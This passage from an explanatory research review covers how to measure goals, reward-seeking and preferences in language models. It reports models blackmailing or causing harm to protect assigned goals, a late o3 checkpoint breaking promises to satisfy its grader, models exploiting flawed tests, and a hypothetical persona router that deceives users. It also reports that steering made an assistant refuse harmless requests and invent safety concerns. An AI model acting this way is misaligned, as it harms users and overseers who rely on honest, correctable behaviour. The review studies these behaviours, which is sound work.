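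They also trained decoders to read the agent's next ten moves all at once. Predicting them together prevents a decoder from guessing each move from the one before. These are the results for the decoder that did best overall:

| What the decoder had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

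Before the model reasons, its activations therefore contain a little information about the route beyond the next move. But routes often go several squares in the same direction, so a decoder that had learned only to repeat the first move would also do much better than the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

After reasoning, the model's next move was easier to decode, but the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to selecting an action. However, the probes read only a few tokens, which come just before the answer after reasoning, and the model can still attend to the map in the prompt. It may still be using map information that the probes don't detect.

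### Whether a decoded goal location is a goal

A probe may locate the goal square even if the model isn't trying to reach it. The prompt marks that square with a symbol, so a model that had read the map carefully for some other reason would probably represent its location too. One control would be to ask the model to count the walls in the same grid. If the probe located the goal square equally well, it would be detecting the model's knowledge of the map rather than its goal.

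A more demanding test would tell the agent to reach the key instead of the goal square. A representation of "the place to go" should then contain the key's location, while a representation of "the square marked as the goal" should still contain that square's location. Altering the representation of "the place to go" should also change where the agent goes, whatever kind of object the target is.

The patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B give no evidence that the model uses the particular copy of the goal's location that the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a grid while inserting activations from a version of the grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens of the map or at the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes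 had worked had no effect, which may be because the model rereads the map in later layers and so undoes the change.

The maze results are stronger because altering the cheese channels changed the network's route. But the edit changed only the network's representation of where the cheese was. It did not replace cheese with a different target or remove the tendency to approach cheese. The channels contain a location that the network often uses as its destination, which is one part of having a goal. Something else must determine whether the network goes to that location in a given maze.

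### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Another approach uses only a model's errors. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas an agent with no stable goal might fail differently on every attempt. Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems tend to act less as if they were pursuing one goal, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. The first evidence came from a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that an intelligent creature's behaviour might look incoherent only because people don't understand its aims.

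Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

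error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes average out to the right answer.

On coding tasks, the researchers scored each attempt by which software tests the model's code passed. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the correct result is 1. For a single test, three invented models would score as follows:

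| Model | Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If q is the pass rate, bias² is (1 − q)² and variance is q(1 − q). They add up to 1 − q, so variance is a fraction q of the total error.

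For a set of tests, the measure divides the total variance by the total error. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5. In effect, the measure is an average pass rate, weighted by how often the model fails each test. A high value means that most of the model's failures are on tests it sometimes passes.

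For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure replaces squared distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions. Other versions gave similar results.

### How error-incoherence changes with length and size

Hägele and colleagues tested models current in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included repairing real software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI risk. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

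Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same in both. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent when the questions were easy and slightly more incoherent when they were hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. In a later, revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and the link with reasoning length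 as their most robust finding.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. However, every model was trained on steps towards the correct point, so the smaller models' bias probably reflects a lack of skill rather than a preference for some other point.

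Averaging E independent answers reduces error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If model B in the table averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, the same as its bias², so its error-incoherence would be 0.5. With sixteen attempts it would be 0.2. The researchers confirmed the 1/E pattern by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file can't average its actions this way, because it often can't undo the first attempt.

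### Why scattered errors don't show divided goals

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have raised several objections, one of which is clear from the table, where Model C is the most incoherent model but also by far the most reliable. Error-incoherence depends on the make-up of a model's errors, not on how many there are. A very capable system with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score close to 1, even if it succeeded at nearly everything it attempted. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score 0.

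There are also other possible reasons why errors vary more when the reasoning is longer. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences between questions, but the question itself may still cause the effect. Perhaps short, plausible arguments lead to only one or two wrong answers, while longer arguments can lead to almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors whichever model made them.

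Random outputs are not evidence that a model has divided goals. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player with one goal would make different moves in identical situations. A model with one goal can also make mistakes that differ from run to run.

Conversely, two mechanisms can compete on every run, and the same one can always win. When a prompt stated that Google developed the iPhone, GPT-2 favoured the false answer about 96% of the time, although recall and copy suppression were working against it. Similarly, a maze network that always went to the corner when the cheese was far away, and always to the cheese when it was near, would have no variance in any single maze. Its errors would count as pure bias even if separate tendencies produced them. To detect this kind of division, we need to compare behaviour across situations instead of repeating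 one.

The tasks also have known correct answers, and there is little reason to expect a model to favour a particular wrong answer to a science question. Hägele and colleagues accept that their tasks involve no meaningful conflict between what training rewards and what developers want. Where there is such a conflict, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would also show little bias during the test, even if it misbehaved afterwards. The results are good evidence that these models fail inconsistently on long, hard problems, but they provide little evidence about how a model would behave if its goals differed from its developers'.

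### Whether training pulls scattered tendencies together

Even if a model begins with many separate tendencies, further training might favour a strategy that replaces or directs them. One candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the process that scores it will reward and then does that. A reward-seeker can use this approach on every task instead of needing a new habit for each new kind.

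On most tasks, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that does what its developers want, because the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced the same choice, and the difference in their behaviour showed whether the grader's preference or the leaders' influenced them more.

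Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leaders insist on a particular kind of loop in code. It might also recognise the prompt as a test and give the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a coding job only by breaking that promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

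| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders prefer honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders prefer finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The early result is harder to interpret because the documents reverse both parties' preferences at once, so the method measures the grader's influence relative to the leaders'. A small difference could mean the early model paid little attention to either party, or that it gave them similar weight. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking to well below its usual rate, so they seem to have made honesty more prominent in general.

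A broader test used three harmless features of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over other parties' preferences as training went on. Their behavior changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents. The method also detected training that rewarded cheating. In versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

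Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general account of how such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressures favor misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. Training diversity may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* argues from a mathematical toy model that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

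A simpler calculation, separate from both of these, shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model has a local trick for each training environment, and each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. Training consists of 1,000 episodes, divided equally between the environments. Every strategy earns full reward where it applies, and its weight grows by 1% with each episode in which it applies. Reward-seeking applies in every episode, so its weight grows about 21,000-fold.

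| Number of environments | Growth of each local trick | Result in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | Local trick leads by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 145-fold | Local trick leads by 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | Reward-seeking leads by 8 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. Dividing it between more environments gives each local trick less training, while the general strategy gets as much as before. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates, but with enough variety it still does.

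Real training may favour the general strategy less. Once a local trick earns full reward, little error is left for another strategy to correct. Similarly, an image classifier that can identify an animal from the background gets a weaker signal for learning the animal's shape. Working out what a grader will reward also takes reasoning that a well-practised habit doesn't need, and the model can get that reasoning wrong.

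Varied training should strengthen anything useful in many environments, which includes arithmetic and careful instruction-following as well as reward-seeking. It favors reward-seeking over doing what developers intend only where graders reward something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several nearby motivations are at least comparably plausible to that of a classic reward-seeker, which wants high reward on the current episode. Models with these different motives could behave alike throughout training.

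Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. In ordinary conversation, a model might rely on habits that please users, and it might reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training environments. In shard theory's terms, reward-seeking could itself be a broad tendency that certain contexts trigger. The method can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

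A model that favours the grader on many tasks could be using one internal estimate of what the grader wants, or a separate set of cues for each kind of task. To find out which, researchers could adapt the approach of the maze experiments. They could locate the model's representation of the grader's preference on a coding task, alter it, and see whether the model's choices also change on an unrelated task, such as whether to keep a promise.

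## Whether preferences are shared across contexts and personas

If a model has one set of goals, its choices should be consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C, and it should keep that order when the wording or the task changes. Researchers can test this from the model's choices alone, then look inside the model for a single representation of how good each option is. But one language model can enact many personas, or characters, with very different preferences. A preference measured in the default persona, the helpful Assistant that most users talk to, may belong to that character or to the network that enacts it.

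### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs winning the right to own property. They asked which of the two the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent.

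They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because a model's answers vary, they used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's value varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that outcome x beats outcome y is

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

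where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.2, a free museum ticket has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference between the means is 0.8 and the square root is also 0.8, so the probability is Φ(1), and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. In practice the calculation runs the other way. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula's probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

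A set of means may not fit a model's preferences well. If losing an umbrella has a mean of −0.4 and the same variance, the ticket must beat it 84% of the time and the parrot 98%. If a model preferred losing the umbrella to getting the parrot, its preferences would form a cycle that no choice of means could reproduce. If a coin toss decided every preference, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%.

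Larger models were also more decisive, and utility functions predicted their held-out choices better. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes on the activations predicted the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and in larger models these predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

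A good fit shows that, in one format, the model chooses as if each outcome had a single score. Separate tendencies could produce the same choices, as with the imagined agent that chose between cheese and a corner, and so could general knowledge of how people feel about parrots and umbrellas. The fit also doesn't show whether the model would use the same scores in a different task.

Some conclusions from fitted utilities are more fragile than others. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates by fitting a curve for the utility of N units of a good X:

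U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

They then calculated how many units of one good were worth as much as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b_Y − b_X)/a), so widening the gap between their curves by 0.7a doubles the rate. A shift too small to change most of a ranking can therefore greatly change an exchange rate.

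### Changing the task or the question

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models make the same choices in different contexts. The models chose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They could reason briefly before answering. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The researchers then compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, 300 comparisons in all. The models' choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of these comparisons, while about 5% would be expected by chance. Even for traits with factual answers, the choices differed in 31%.

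In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of preferences stayed the same across contexts, but rankings within a category changed, and the typical exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47. These changes were far larger than those from rewording the prompt or resampling, the tests earlier studies had used to show that preferences were stable.

In the country experiment, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the fewest significant shifts (15 of 60), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most (33 of 60). More capable models may therefore be more coherent within a context and more responsive to a change of context. These two traits may be compatible, because a model writing a video script has to speak as the presenter and may choose what a presenter would say. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, but a writing task can imply one.

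Other work compares different ways of asking about the same thing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to six models and had them estimate how much the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says that the user would pay $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and $300 for flight B, which costs $280. Flight A is then the better deal by $30. If asked how B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the model should say that it must fall by $30.

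Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 41.7–87.5% of comparisons, and in 2.1–12.5% they clearly favoured different offers. This is weak evidence about the models' own preferences, because they were judging somebody else's, and people also answer such questions inconsistently. It does show that the models don't reliably work out one value for an item and reuse it across questions.

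A model's stated reasons can also differ from the pattern in its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted the choices with

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + Σ β_f · d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice was the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

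The formula's errors explain part of that gap. When it predicts the wrong option, its most important attribute favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to give that attribute as its reason. If such cases never match, the agreement among correctly predicted choices is 61.0/80.4, or about 76%. The models' explanations are therefore informative but unreliable.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preferences in standard economic tests with behaviour in three games. In one game, a player can keep tokens or put them into a shared fund, where each token returns less than one to the player but more than one to the two players together. The researchers gave three models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, such as their own earnings, the other player's earnings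 or the environment. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to each of these, allowing for short-sighted planning and random mistakes.

Preferences estimated from the 15 tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but preferences and decision habits estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that something stable carries over between the games, though they also share a format. In all three, the model chooses a number from 0 to 10 each round and is told the other player's strategy in advance.

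### Choosing between a goal and a harm

The form of a question matters more when the choice is dangerous. In some safety tests, a model can protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several forms of such conflicts, combining 14 goals with 18 harms that range from minor disruption to 100 deaths.

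First they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From these answers they gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. They then used the scores to predict the margin, which is the logit for the harmful answer minus the logit for refusing:

margin ≈ α + β_G · G − β_H · H

A fit using these scores explained 56% of the variance on held-out pairs, although none of the questions used to produce the scores had compared a goal with a harm. The scores therefore helped predict answers to a different kind of question, which is better evidence of a shared scale than a good fit within one format. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and harm raised the figure to 81%, so the scores leave a good deal unexplained.

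The researchers then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond. In the mailbox versions, the model acted over several steps in a simulated office inbox.

| How the model meets the conflict | Harmful choice |
|---|---|
| Full scenario, answers with one letter | 37.5% |
| Full scenario, describes its action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Full scenario, makes one tool call | 73.8% |
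| Mailbox, relevant messages open, harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, relevant messages open, must work out what would save the goal | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, must also find the messages | 2.8% |

Jaipersaud and Creager split each rate into two factors:

P(harm) = P(the model settles the conflict) × P(harm, if it settles the conflict)

The harm rate is the share of responses that settled the conflict multiplied by the share of those that were harmful. It is 0.869 × 0.849 = 0.738 for the tool call and 0.917 × 0.521 = 0.478 for the written sentence. The tool call therefore raised the rate by making harm more common among the responses that settled the conflict. In the last row of the table, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of runs, so the 2.8% harm rate doesn't mean that it nearly always refused. Fewer than one in five of the remaining runs ended in harm.

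Adding a fictional scenario moved the model's margins towards refusal by a roughly constant amount and mostly preserved which conflicts were most likely to end in harm, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This may be because the model has a fairly stable ranking of priorities and a threshold for acting that depends on the situation. Trhlik and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a stable broad order and unstable exchange rates. However, the goal-and-harm experiments tested only one model, from 2024.

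### A preference direction that works for several characters

These studies measure behaviour, so they can't show whether different contexts use different representations of value or the same one with different inputs. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a representation of value in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose between pairs of tasks, which included ordinary requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They fitted a Thurstonian utility for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the residual stream at the end of a prompt containing only the task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on tasks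 from a topic left out of training.

A probe might predict the utilities by recognising the topic, since the Assistant tends to like some topics more than others. To test this, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about, and it predicted the utilities less well. They also kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese". The resulting changes in the first probe's scores for tasks about the topic in the prompt had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices.

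To test whether Gemma uses the preference vector, the researchers showed it two tasks, added the vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The change was at most 6% of the activations' average length. At the greatest strength, Gemma chose the task with the vector added about 99% of the time and the task with it subtracted about 1% of the time. An equally large change in a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

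They then gave Gemma different personas. One was Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. His utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. When the researchers applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under the Kross prompt, its scores had a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's utilities. This correlation should have been negative if the preference vector contained only the Assistant's opinion of each task. The prediction is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variance, but it has the right sign. Among seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, each persona's probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest.

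The Assistant's vector also steered all six other personas. On average, it moved the share of choices for the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. On open-ended questions with no tasks to choose between, the same vector made the evil persona more evil, while the Assistant's evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale.

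These results suggest that personas share a mechanism for evaluating tasks but can evaluate the same task differently. The probe's weights stay the same for all personas, while the activations a task produces depend on the persona. If so, a request for a threatening letter would score low under the Assistant persona and higher under Damien Kross, and later layers would use the score in the same way for both. Similarly, researchers could change the location stored in the maze network's cheese channels without changing how the network used that information.

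Sharing across personas is incomplete even in Gemma. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one persona to another persona's activations, its scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the active persona. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. A probe trained on one persona evidently captures what is specific to that persona as well as what the personas share.

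Steering with this direction can change Gemma's choices, but the direction isn't necessary for them. When the researchers deleted it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Deleting random directions changed more choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, so the model can manage without this one. After deleting it, they could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, but not on new ones.

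The probe predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma, but in a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, steering along its direction moved Qwen's choices by just 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The researchers also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's, so the sadist may have its own preference representations.

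But training a persona into the weights doesn't always prevent transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model predicted the preferences of eleven characters trained into the weights better than the similarity between their tastes and the ordinary model's did. It also worked for a misaligned version whose tastes were slightly opposed to the original's. The sadist result may therefore come from Qwen's size or design, or from how the researchers trained the character. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use shared representations for its personas, while a larger one can keep them separate. If so, the evidence from Gemma would overstate how unified the preferences of the largest models are.

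It is also unclear what the vector represents. It separates true statements from false ones, and in Gemma the separation reverses when the model is prompted to be a compulsive liar. Strong steering towards the negative end made the Assistant refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while steering towards the positive end made it turn down some work as beneath it. The vector might represent how good something is from the current character's point of view, or how well it suits that character. Task choices alone can't easily distinguish these two possibilities, because characters usually choose what suits them.

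### Conflicts between values on one axis

A single score for each task doesn't show why the model likes it. Developers often care about particular values, such as honesty and privacy, and some write a constitution, a document that sets out which value should take priority when two conflict. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) asked whether a model represents different value conflicts in a common form. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Another AI model judged how well each response preserved the two values.

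For each pair of values, the researchers fitted a direction in activation space that predicted which value the response would favour. They then looked for one axis that these directions shared and gave each value i a position λ_i on it. The predicted margin in favour of value i over value j is

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j) · (A · h)

where h is the activation vector and A is the shared axis, so A · h is a single number. This makes it possible to predict a conflict that was not in the training data. If the researchers have positions for honesty and privacy from their conflicts with other values, they can subtract one from the other without using any examples of honesty against privacy.

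On pairs left out in this way, the average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81 across five models (0.5 is chance). For conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, performance was close to that of a direction fitted to the pair itself. It was weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as harmlessness and privacy.

For example, if harmlessness were at 0.6 on the axis, privacy at 0.5 and helpfulness at −0.5, harmlessness and helpfulness would be 1.1 apart, but harmlessness and privacy would be only 0.1 apart. The axis would then have little to do with the conflict between harmlessness and privacy, and a small error in either position could reverse the sign of their difference and predict the wrong winner. Che and Wu saw such reversals when they used only ten pairs, just one of which connected privacy to the other values. Honesty and fairness ended up on the wrong side of privacy.

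With only one axis, every conflict uses the same number, A · h, and the positions determine its sign and size. AUROC ignores size, so the positions only have to put the two values in the right order along the axis. The result is therefore good evidence of a broad contrast between doing what the user wants and holding back, as Che and Wu also suggest, but much weaker evidence of an organised map of ten values. Deleting a refusal direction left most of the axis's predictive power, so the axis isn't just a refusal signal.

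The axis also affects behaviour, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. A judge scored responses with a margin from −100 to 100. Across eight conflicts, steering along directions built from other pairs of values moved this margin by an average of 42.8 points, always towards the intended value. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions moved it by 3.2. The effect was small for the conflict between honesty and wellbeing.

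### Whether anything lies behind the character

A shared mechanism for preferences fits a wider theory of AI assistants, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate the people and characters in it. In post-training, developers adjust the model to respond well to users, and according to the theory this mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, users talk to something like a character in a story, and the character's traits explain most of what the AI does.

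The theory explains why a model trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked may also start to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more plausible. The same training doesn't have this broad effect if the prompts ask for flawed code, because the model is then only following instructions. There is also evidence from inside GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

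The theory leaves open whether the network has goals besides the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism they call a router chooses which character to run and could pursue a goal that none of the characters has.

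In one example, a router switches a model between two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who would honestly say that he doesn't know. The system as a whole would deceive its users without any character lying, and a probe for dishonesty in the active character might find nothing.

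One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's voice. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide the next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although a fair coin is equally likely to land on either. Before post-training, the model gave the two results about equal probability.

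This counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which the model would only predict what a user is likely to write, but it leaves several explanations open. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or the model may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. A useful follow-up would be to repeat the coin toss in conversations where the model has been playing Damien Kross. If the coin then favoured harmful tasks, the preference would belong to whichever character was active. If it still favoured the dice, the preference would come from something more permanent than the active character.

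Other observations count against a strong shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 gets a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continues the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a purely pre-trained model would. Gilg and colleagues also found no sign that all personas share one underlying set of preferences. When a probe mispredicted a persona's preferences, its errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, with no additional lean towards the Assistant's. But the probes learned from characters' choices between tasks, so they could easily miss a goal that rarely affected those choices or that worked by changing which character was active.

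Marks and colleagues are undecided and expect the answer to depend on how developers train future models. Networks that learn chess or Go by reinforcement learning alone become strongly goal-directed without any characters to draw on, so language models could also develop goals outside the Assistant if post-training became much longer. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but they didn't notice their theory becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave.

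## Whether a shared workspace unifies a model's reasoning

Whatever character a model is playing, it has to keep track of intermediate results, such as which country a question is about or the value of a sum in brackets. If every circuit kept its own copy of these results, the model's reasoning could be as fragmented as its heuristics. A store shared by many circuits would partly unify the reasoning, even if the circuits stayed separate.

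According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the human brain has a shared workspace that connects specialised processes for tasks such as vision, language and movement. These processes run in parallel and mostly in isolation, but all of them can read information in the workspace, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind or use it for something new. Pieces of information compete for the limited space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe entry in the brain as sudden and all-or-nothing, an effect called ignition. The theory is an account of consciousness, but researchers can test its claims about the flow of information without settling whether a model is conscious.

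In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar store in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so the researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. The logit lens, which reads each layer as though it were the last, works poorly in early layers, partly because the same concept can have different directions in different layers. The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this by measuring how a small change in one layer affects the final one:

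J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one, t′. The derivative is a matrix, known as a Jacobian, that gives the effect of each entry of the first vector on each entry of the second. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The lens then turns an activation h into a score for every token:

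lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to compute logits, and norm is the rescaling step before it. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

On a single prompt, a change might make the model output "spider" for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts and later positions finds directions that generally make "spider" more likely at some point. The lens therefore lists words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it is about to output them.

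Every token has one such direction in each layer, its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums that use only a few:

a_1·v_1 + … + a_k·v_k, with every a at least 0 and k usually no more than 25

The v's are J-lens vectors and the a's are their strengths. The vectors resemble the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each has a word attached. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this form closest to it, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variance.

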